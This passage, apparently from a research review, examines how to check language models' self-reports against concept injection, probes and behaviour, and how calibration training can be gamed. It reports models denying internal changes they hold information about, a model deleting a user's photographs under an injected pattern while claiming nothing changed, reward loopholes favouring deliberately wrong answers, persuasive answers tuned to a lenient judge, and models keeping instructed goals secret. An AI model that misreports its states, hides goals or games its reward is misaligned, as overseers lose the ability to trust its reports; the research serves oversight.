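The base model answers yes equally often with and without an injection, so its answers carry no information. The released model hardly ever answers yes. Removing the refusal pattern makes its denials more informative but also causes some false alarms, so the released model's failure to report injections is partly due to a tendency toward denial that it learned in training. All three rows concern detecting an injection. The released model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 4.6% of trials, compared with 24.1% for the model with the refusal pattern removed.

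Detection also depends on the concept. At a higher strength, the released model detected 66% of injections for the easier half of 500 concepts and 9% for the harder half. A single detection rate would therefore mislead a team, much as a single compass correction for every heading would mislead a pilot.

A prompt can also ruin the test. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) measured 75.2% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B under one prompt. When they added a document favourable to the idea of introspection, accuracy dropped to 37.9%, mainly because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

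*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports that larger models generally do better. When comparing the strengths of injections, three Gemma 4 models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest, though the trend was not perfectly regular across all the tests.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. They read the model's answer from the first word of its reply, so they didn't need a judge model. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

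| Model | Right position, when there was an injection | False alarms, when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

These averages overstate the models' performance, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round. Results also varied widely with how the words were labelled, which the averages don't show. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 26 of 30 trials that had none.

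Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. The study's main result is that each model has a set of 32 "gate" heads that affect whether it reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that help select the position. When Zou and colleagues copied gate activity from a trial with an injection at one word and router activity from a trial with an injection at another, the model usually gave the position from the router trial. When they reset the gate heads to their activity without an injection, the model answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location, so a model can deny a change while holding information about it.

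### What does the model notice?

A model that reports an injection may have noticed only that something is unusual. Lindsey's experiment had normal trials and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that were unusual for another reason. In these, they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, and they did not alter its activations.

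Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, but they also labelled many prompt manipulations as injections. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulations from injections. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

Singh and colleagues argue that true introspection requires part of the network to represent the model's own states as such. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect injections very well without representing anything about them. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change, arises inside the network and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The two sides disagree more about what counts as introspection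 than about what the models did.

The distinction still matters to anyone using the reports. The red flags in the jet at London City warned the pilots that the heading was invalid, but did not show them the correct one. Detection of an injection looks similar. In tests of Qwen and Llama models, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found no false alarms in 80 control trials, but the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. "Apple" was a common wrong answer. It was also one of the most common words in the false alarms of a Claude Opus 4 variant that Lindsey tested, so it may be little more than a default guess.

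Another of Lindsey's experiments supports the favourable reading. Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 tended to call it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for that word into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and even to give a reason. Its answer evidently drew on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should. But the model had never chosen the word, so the experiment also shows that a report can faithfully follow an internal state and still be false.

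Locating an injection may also require less than it seems to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected patterns into one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer with a probe's. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model had reached 89.6%. It may only have learned to report a trace that was already obvious. Accuracy also depended heavily on the injection layer, and fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues used layer 6 instead of layer 0.

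The strongest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's computation as it worked on an ordinary test question, for example by scaling up the activity at one layer, and then asked the model whether anything had changed. For comparison, Ferrara included sham runs with no alteration and runs with random alterations meant to disrupt the output just as much. Ferrara also showed another copy of the model only the visible text, to test how much an outsider could work out from it.

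Ferrara used the AUC to measure how well the answers separated altered runs from sham runs. It was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, where 0.5 is chance. Information about the alterations was still present in the two models Ferrara examined most closely, where probes detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

Qwen2.5 7B answered the yes-or-no question the same way every time, but it was less confident in that answer after a real alteration. Its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647, so a team could learn more from its confidence than from its answer. But because the comparison is with sham runs, the model may have been responding to disruption in general, not to the particular change.

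Ferrara's result is compatible with Lindsey's because Ferrara tested smaller models and scaled up a layer, which gives a model no concept to name. Lindsey also found that random vectors were harder to detect than concepts. Opus 4.1 detected only nine in 100 random vectors, even at four times the usual strength.

### Reading the state with a probe

Injection works only for states that an experimenter has created. To check a report about a state that arose by itself, researchers usually read the state with a probe. In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi built probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight open models. For the happiness probe, they had each model answer neutral questions, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave the direction that the probe measures.

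Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so they could not affect the next turn. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings fell.

Asking the model for a rating moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply moved it just as far. Where rating and probe were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and its reading afterwards explained 13.6%. A pilot can read the compass without turning the aircraft, but asking for a rating changes the model's state, and the rating mostly reflects the changed state.

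The ratings were not specific either. A rating was more closely tied to its own probe than to any of the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state, compared with the eight expected by chance. Using a more sensitive test, Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings were slightly more closely tied to the right probe, but neither this difference nor the link between ratings and the state before the question increased consistently with model size, up to 27 billion parameters.

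When the rating and the probe disagree, either could be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes by pushing the model's activations along each probe's direction and asking a judge model which replies sounded happier, more focused and so on. The judge chose correctly in a median of 82% of cases. The probes therefore capture something real, but it may be the mood of the text rather than the model's internal state. The probes' labels came from telling a model to be happy, and a model can write cheerful text on instruction whatever its state.

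Agreement between a report and a probe can also mislead. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned to predict labels that a probe had assigned from their activations, apparently by consulting those activations. The labels concerned whether a described action was unethical, which anyone can judge from the description. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on scrambled labels, so that the labels could no longer be inferred from the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. The reports and the probe had agreed in the earlier experiment because both depended on the text.

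A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Rubin and colleagues trained probes on networks whose weights were still random. Just after the list, the probes picked the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% without an injection. An untrained network has no beliefs to report, so a probe's success is not enough to show that a model "knows" something and is failing to say it.

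Ferrara (2026) combined injection, probes and behaviour in one study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Earlier researchers had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to three models' activations while they did neutral tasks, then asked the models what had changed. Qwen2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. When Ferrara kept adding the direction during the question and the answer, at about the strength the earlier researchers had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

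The state showed up in both of the other references. A probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B was also given two buttons, one that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern. Someone relying on the model's own account would have missed a change with serious effects.

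But "pain" may be the wrong label. When Ferrara had a model complete the words "I feel:" with the pattern injected, words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in nine of ten completions at the usual strength. Words for physical pain appeared in none of the 160 completions across all patterns and strengths. The probe's near-perfect score shows that it can recognise the pattern Ferrara injected, but not that the pattern is pain. A wrong label could explain why the models did not choose "pain" from the list, but not why the standard version of Qwen2.5 32B reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports.

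### Waiting to see what the model does

Behaviour is the easiest reference to observe. If a model predicts its own choice, someone can wait for the choice and compare the two. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several tasks. In one, a model had to predict a particular word of its reply to a prompt, such as the fifth, without writing the reply first. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%. On average across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

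That advantage suggests the model has some access to information that outsiders lack, but it doesn't have to inspect itself to get it. It may simulate the beginning of the reply internally and read off the word. Singh and colleagues accept that this simulation uses privileged information, but they would not call it introspection in the strong sense.

In another task, Naphade and colleagues recorded what a model chose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length, then asked it to predict those choices without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. In a different model, they found that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest led to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the predictions may have been closer because the model analyzed the dilemmas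 more carefully, without knowing any more about itself.

A stricter test gives the model preferences that nobody could guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden weights, from −100 to 100, for five features of some product. The score of an option was

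score = sum over features of weight × (feature's position within its range, from 0 to 1)

and the character preferred the option with the higher score. For example, suppose a character choosing a washing machine gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50. Machine A is quieter than B by 0.3 of the range and dearer by 0.4. A's score is then higher by 30 − 20 = 10, so the character chooses A. With the two weights swapped, A's score would be lower by 25 and the character would choose B. Enough choices of this kind reveal the weights.

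The training data contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports therefore became accurate later than its choices did, and without any training on reporting.

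The result does not hold for every model. Models in the same family with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model with 14 billion parameters gave much better reports when the researchers let only its early layers change during training. The researchers suspect that a preference stored late in the network comes after the stages that could put it into words.

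Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of causal grounding that could be measured without comparing reports with behaviour. They estimated how much each part of the trained additions to the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 (standard deviation 0.26) for models with accurate reports and 0.08 (standard deviation 0.10) for models with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlap. If similarity were normally distributed in both, a randomly chosen accurate model would score below a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 18% of the time. The measure can therefore be used to compare groups of models, but it isn't reliable enough to certify an individual model.

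Behaviour is a good reference in this experiment because the researchers knew the true weights and could check the choices against them. In ordinary use, nobody has set the preferences, and a true report may not match what the model does. A model could accurately report that it gives little weight to price, then choose the cheapest option because the user has a small budget. It could also choose differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. A baseless report could also come true, because a model that has just stated a preference may act on it to be consistent.

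### Would any of these justify a reset?

Resetting a model's report about an internal state would mean replacing it with the reference's value. Injection cannot supply that value in ordinary use, because the experimenter has not put a state into the model. At best, injection measures how often a model notices a state, and a team could try to use that rate to correct the model's reports.

Suppose a model says it notices something unusual in 1% of conversations. With Opus 4.1's detection rate of 20% and no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true rate of unusual states of 5%, but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives zero. A hundred control trials without a false alarm can't rule out the 1% rate, since a model with that rate would pass all of them 37% of the time. The correction also assumes that models notice natural states as often as injected ones. Lindsey warns that injection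 puts a model in an unnatural setting, and it is unclear how the results carry over to normal conditions.

A pilot resets the heading indicator because it is useful between checks, but the models' reports in Ferrara's pain study were never useful. A probe supplies a value at any moment, so if it is accurate, the team should read it instead of asking the model. Copying the value of a mislabeled probe would replace one doubtful figure with another. For mood ratings, the team would also have to decide whether the right value was the one before the question or the one after it.

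The case for a reset is strongest when the reference is behaviour and the report is a prediction of that behaviour. If a model reports a weight of −100 for price but its choices imply −50, a team that wants to predict similar choices should use −50. In the experiment with fictitious characters, using the weights implied by the choices would have helped a lot after 1,000 training steps and much less after 3,000. The researchers could estimate a character's weights from sixteen choices, but this works only for preferences that follow a simple formula. Real preferences may change with the wording of the question or the other options available, and the team would then need new choices for each situation.

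## What changes when a model is trained to match the check?

When a pilot resets a heading indicator, the knob turns the card and leaves the gyro as it was. A team can likewise correct an AI system's self-reports without changing the model, but it can also train the model to give reports that match the reference. That training then affects every later report, and so does any error in the reference.

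### Three ways to change a self-report

An output correction, such as temperature scaling, is the closest equivalent to the heading indicator's knob. The team can refit or remove it at any time without changing the model's answers.

A team can also give the model information in the conversation, such as how its earlier attempts turned out. This doesn't change the weights either, but the result depends on how the model uses the information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs, about half of which the models could do. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

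By the ninth job, every model still overestimated its chances. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and learned to accept only about half the jobs, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed, and it roughly broke even. Most models became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do. In a separate test on longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, so a longer record doesn't always help. All these models are at least a year old.

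Training changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The nearest equivalent in the cockpit is the latitude nut, which changes how the gyro itself behaves.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared versions of all three. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had to guess. One version earned rewards only for correct answers, and another also earned them for calibrated confidence. The table gives their calibration errors in percentage points.

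| Version | Trained task | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53 | 40 |
| Trained for correctness only | 37 | 46 |
| Same model, told to analyse its uncertainty first | 34 | 39 |
| Same model, with confidence from a separate classifier | 7 | 24 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 3 | 21 |

The classifier is a second model that reads the question and answer and supplies its own confidence, so it works as an output correction. It achieved most of what training did, though it required running two large models. Training separated right answers from wrong ones better on the other tasks, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.58. The instruction to analyse uncertainty helped only a little, but it gave the model no feedback on past answers.

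Unlike an output correction, training can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Damani and colleagues trained models on maths problems and gave one version worked examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand. That version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

### Why a squared-error reward favours calibrated confidence

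The calibration reward is the Brier score with a minus sign. Suppose a model states confidence q, and the marker will pass its answer with probability m. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer passes and q² if it fails, so the expected loss is

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected loss is smallest when the model states q = m, the actual chance that its answer will pass. If that chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected loss of 0.16, while stating 60% or 100% gives 0.20.

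The formula also reveals a loophole. The remaining loss, m(1 − m), is zero when m is zero, so a model can avoid all loss by giving an answer that is certain to fail and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding one point for a correct answer:

reward = mark − (q − mark)²

Here the mark is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When the model's stated chance of passing, q, equals its real chance, m, the expected reward is m − m(1 − m), or m². This rises with m, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to pass and stating that answer's real chance of passing.

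If the squared error counts double, the expected reward becomes m(2m − 1), which is negative whenever m is below 50%. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence then earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen model, again using questions with some paragraphs removed. The table shows the percentage of questions the model got right.

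| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness, with the squared error counted once | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, with the squared error counted twice | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Double counting did proportionally more harm on harder questions, as the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't predict how far a particular model will exploit the loophole. Double counting reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems and made hardly any difference on another.

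### A faulty judge teaches the model to predict the judge

In the derivation, m is the chance that the marker passes the answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. The proof by Damani and colleagues covers pass-or-fail marks from any source, so a reward based on a judge's marks trains the model to state the judge's pass rate. With the lenient judge described earlier, a model that is right half the time would learn to state 67.5%. It would be perfectly calibrated to the judge's marks, so checking against them would not reveal the error.

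The same reward affects which answers the model gives. Suppose it can give either a plain answer that is right 60% of the time and that the judge passes 73% of the time, or a long, persuasive answer that is right 40% of the time and that the judge passes 80% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.53 and 0.64, so training favours the persuasive answer. The model would then state 80% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time.

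Damani and colleagues largely avoided this problem in training by using exact answer keys. They chose maths problems with numerical answers because marking errors can make training unstable. But a small judge model marked four of the six other tasks in the table above. It had the correct answers to compare with, which makes mistakes less likely but still possible.

If the judge's error rates are known, a team can correct the marks before computing the loss. For the lenient judge, whose sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity 0.60, each pass counts as 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or 1.09, and each fail as −0.40 ÷ 0.55, or −0.73. If the model is right half the time, the corrected marks average 0.675 × 1.09 − 0.325 × 0.73, or 0.50, so reporting the true 50% gives the smallest expected squared error. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes this approach and develops a related one that corrects the score instead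 of the marks.

*Replication Markets* (2020) notes that the difficulty is finding a reference with known error rates. Training makes this harder because the model's answers change as it learns. Error rates measured on plain answers won't apply to persuasive ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore argues that a judge's scores must stay calibrated as the trained model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that a more accurate judge fixes only marking errors. If the judge's instructions describe the wrong goal, the model will learn that goal even from a perfect judge.

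### Does calibration training carry over?

On the six tasks outside its training, the model that Damani and colleagues trained for calibration as well as correctness had a calibration error of 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained only for correctness. An error of 21 points is still large, so a user who saw 90% confidence on a subject unfamiliar to the model would have good reason to discount it.

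A later experiment had a worse result. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with a squared-error reward on trivia and search-engine questions. Its calibration error on those questions fell from 42.0 points to 15.7. On school maths, which the training left out, its error was 33.3 points, compared with 32.2 for the untrained model and 22.3 for the untrained model when it reasoned first.

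This was not an exact replication, because Jenane and colleagues kept the answers fixed and trained only the confidence, through a small add-on to the weights. The model did get better at ranking its maths answers, with the AUC rising from 0.54 to 0.67. The training therefore seems to have transferred some ability to tell which answers were doubtful, but not the right level of confidence. An output correction fitted on marked maths answers could probably fix the level, so training doesn't remove the need for this correction, which is the equivalent of turning the heading indicator's knob.

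Jenane and colleagues got much better results with a different training target. They measured how much the model's repeated answers to a question varied, used marked answers to convert that variation into a probability, and trained the model to state that probability. The error was 7.2 points on the trained subjects and 3.2 on maths. The conversion may explain why variation was a good guide here, when agreement among a model's own answers was such a poor one for Hedna and colleagues.

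### Training other kinds of report

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how they make choices. They first taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters with random preferences, a design Atkinson and colleagues later used with open models. They then gave the models correct reports of half the characters' preferences and tested the models' reports on the other half. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the models' choices.

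| Preferences tested | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones from the earlier training | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| The models' own, for new characters | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The second row tests transfer, because the researchers had not put those preferences into the models. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variation in the weights unexplained. Common sense may account for some of the correlation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that most untrained Qwen3 models already reported such everyday preferences better than chance, perhaps because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. But GPT-4o already had common sense before the training, so common sense alone wouldn't explain the improvement.

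Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with weighted features, and they leave open whether the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have reported stored knowledge about themselves without monitoring each choice as they made it. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the models' choices.

Training a model to make one kind of admission can also lead it to make another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which a model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They tested the trained and original models on long tasks whose instructions gave the model a goal and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model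 nearly always admitted its goal, and when it had none, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of admissions that are true. The score rose from 0 to 0.98. A model that admitted to a hidden goal every time would score only 0.67, since half the runs had none. However, the goals were in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it could read. The training also didn't make the model less likely to pursue those goals.

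OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" trains a model to give its main answer and then a separate confession. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for honesty does not depend on how well the model did the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. If confessing reduced the task reward, the model would learn to keep quiet. *Split Personality Training* goes further and puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during the main task. Training the reporter then cannot change how the model does its work, so this method is more like turning the heading indicator's knob than the other kinds of training are.

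A model's self-reports are less dependable when training doesn't reward them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to train a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times. The model could already admit failure, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 resulting versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even a rounding difference, caused by the computer grouping the same calculations differently, could produce a very different admission rate.

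Checking one version's honesty may therefore reveal little about the next version's, even if both solve the same share of problems. Feng and colleagues roughly halved the spread by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. Rewarding the model directly for admissions also works, but only while it still makes some, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears. The spread was much smaller in Gemma and Phi models.

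### When the measure becomes the target

The general objection to training on a check is Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later stated more broadly that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target.

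*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites four forms of the effect distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant, and each could affect self-reports:

- **Regressional:** the version with the best score is partly the luckiest one.
- **Extremal:** a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail on the strange ones that long training produces.
- **Causal:** training a model to say "I may be wrong" more often doesn't make it check its work.
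- **Adversarial:** a model that can tell what the judge rewards may produce exactly that.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a model was trained against a learned reward. The model's score kept improving, but after a certain point its actual quality declined. The usual training charts did not show the decline, and only a separate evaluation could reveal it.

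How much harm this does depends on the reference. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimising a measure stays useful if extremely good results are more common than extreme measurement errors. If the errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from them, and optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. An exact answer key leaves few errors to exploit, so the objection is weak against Damani and colleagues' results on their trained task, but much stronger against a confession marked by a judge model.

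### What would keep the check useful?

A team can keep a reference out of training and use it only for testing. The reference's errors need to be as independent as possible of the training judge's. If the lenient judge also marked the test questions, the model that had learned to state 67.5% would still look perfectly calibrated, even if those questions were new. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, re-marked answers on tasks not used in training with two more judges from other model families. Human marks would be a stronger test, since models from different families may still share mistakes.

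A team also has to avoid using the held-out reference to choose between versions of a model. If a check wrongly passes one in ten models whose reports are unreliable, a team that keeps retraining such a model until a version passes has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, even if the reports never improve. Feng and colleagues' retrained versions differed widely, so choosing among versions could strongly affect the result of a check.

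Another option is a different kind of check that isn't used in training. Atkinson and colleagues' measure of similarity between choosing and reporting is one example, because it compares the parts of the network used for each task, regardless of the report's content. In models with accurate reports, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In models with inaccurate reports, choosing relied most on layer 49, while reporting still relied on layer 38. Such a check first needs testing on models whose reports are known to be right or wrong. It would probably lose its value if training rewarded similarity directly, since a model might learn to use the same layer for both tasks without reporting any more accurately.

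Evidence of transfer is another answer to the objection. If training on trivia improves reports about something quite different, the model has probably learned more than the trivia marker's habits. But checking those other reports also requires a reliable reference. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training data. In one case, a judge model counted 420 of 500 self-reports as true descriptions of the broad behaviour. Human raters who checked the reports that the judge had classed as broad agreed with only about 30% of its verdicts.

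Tests of transfer also need control models that have nothing to confess. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed to a specific, sinister-sounding aim, although nobody had planted one. The wording of the question largely determined the details of the confession. Without the control, a reader could easily have taken such a confession as evidence that the method worked.
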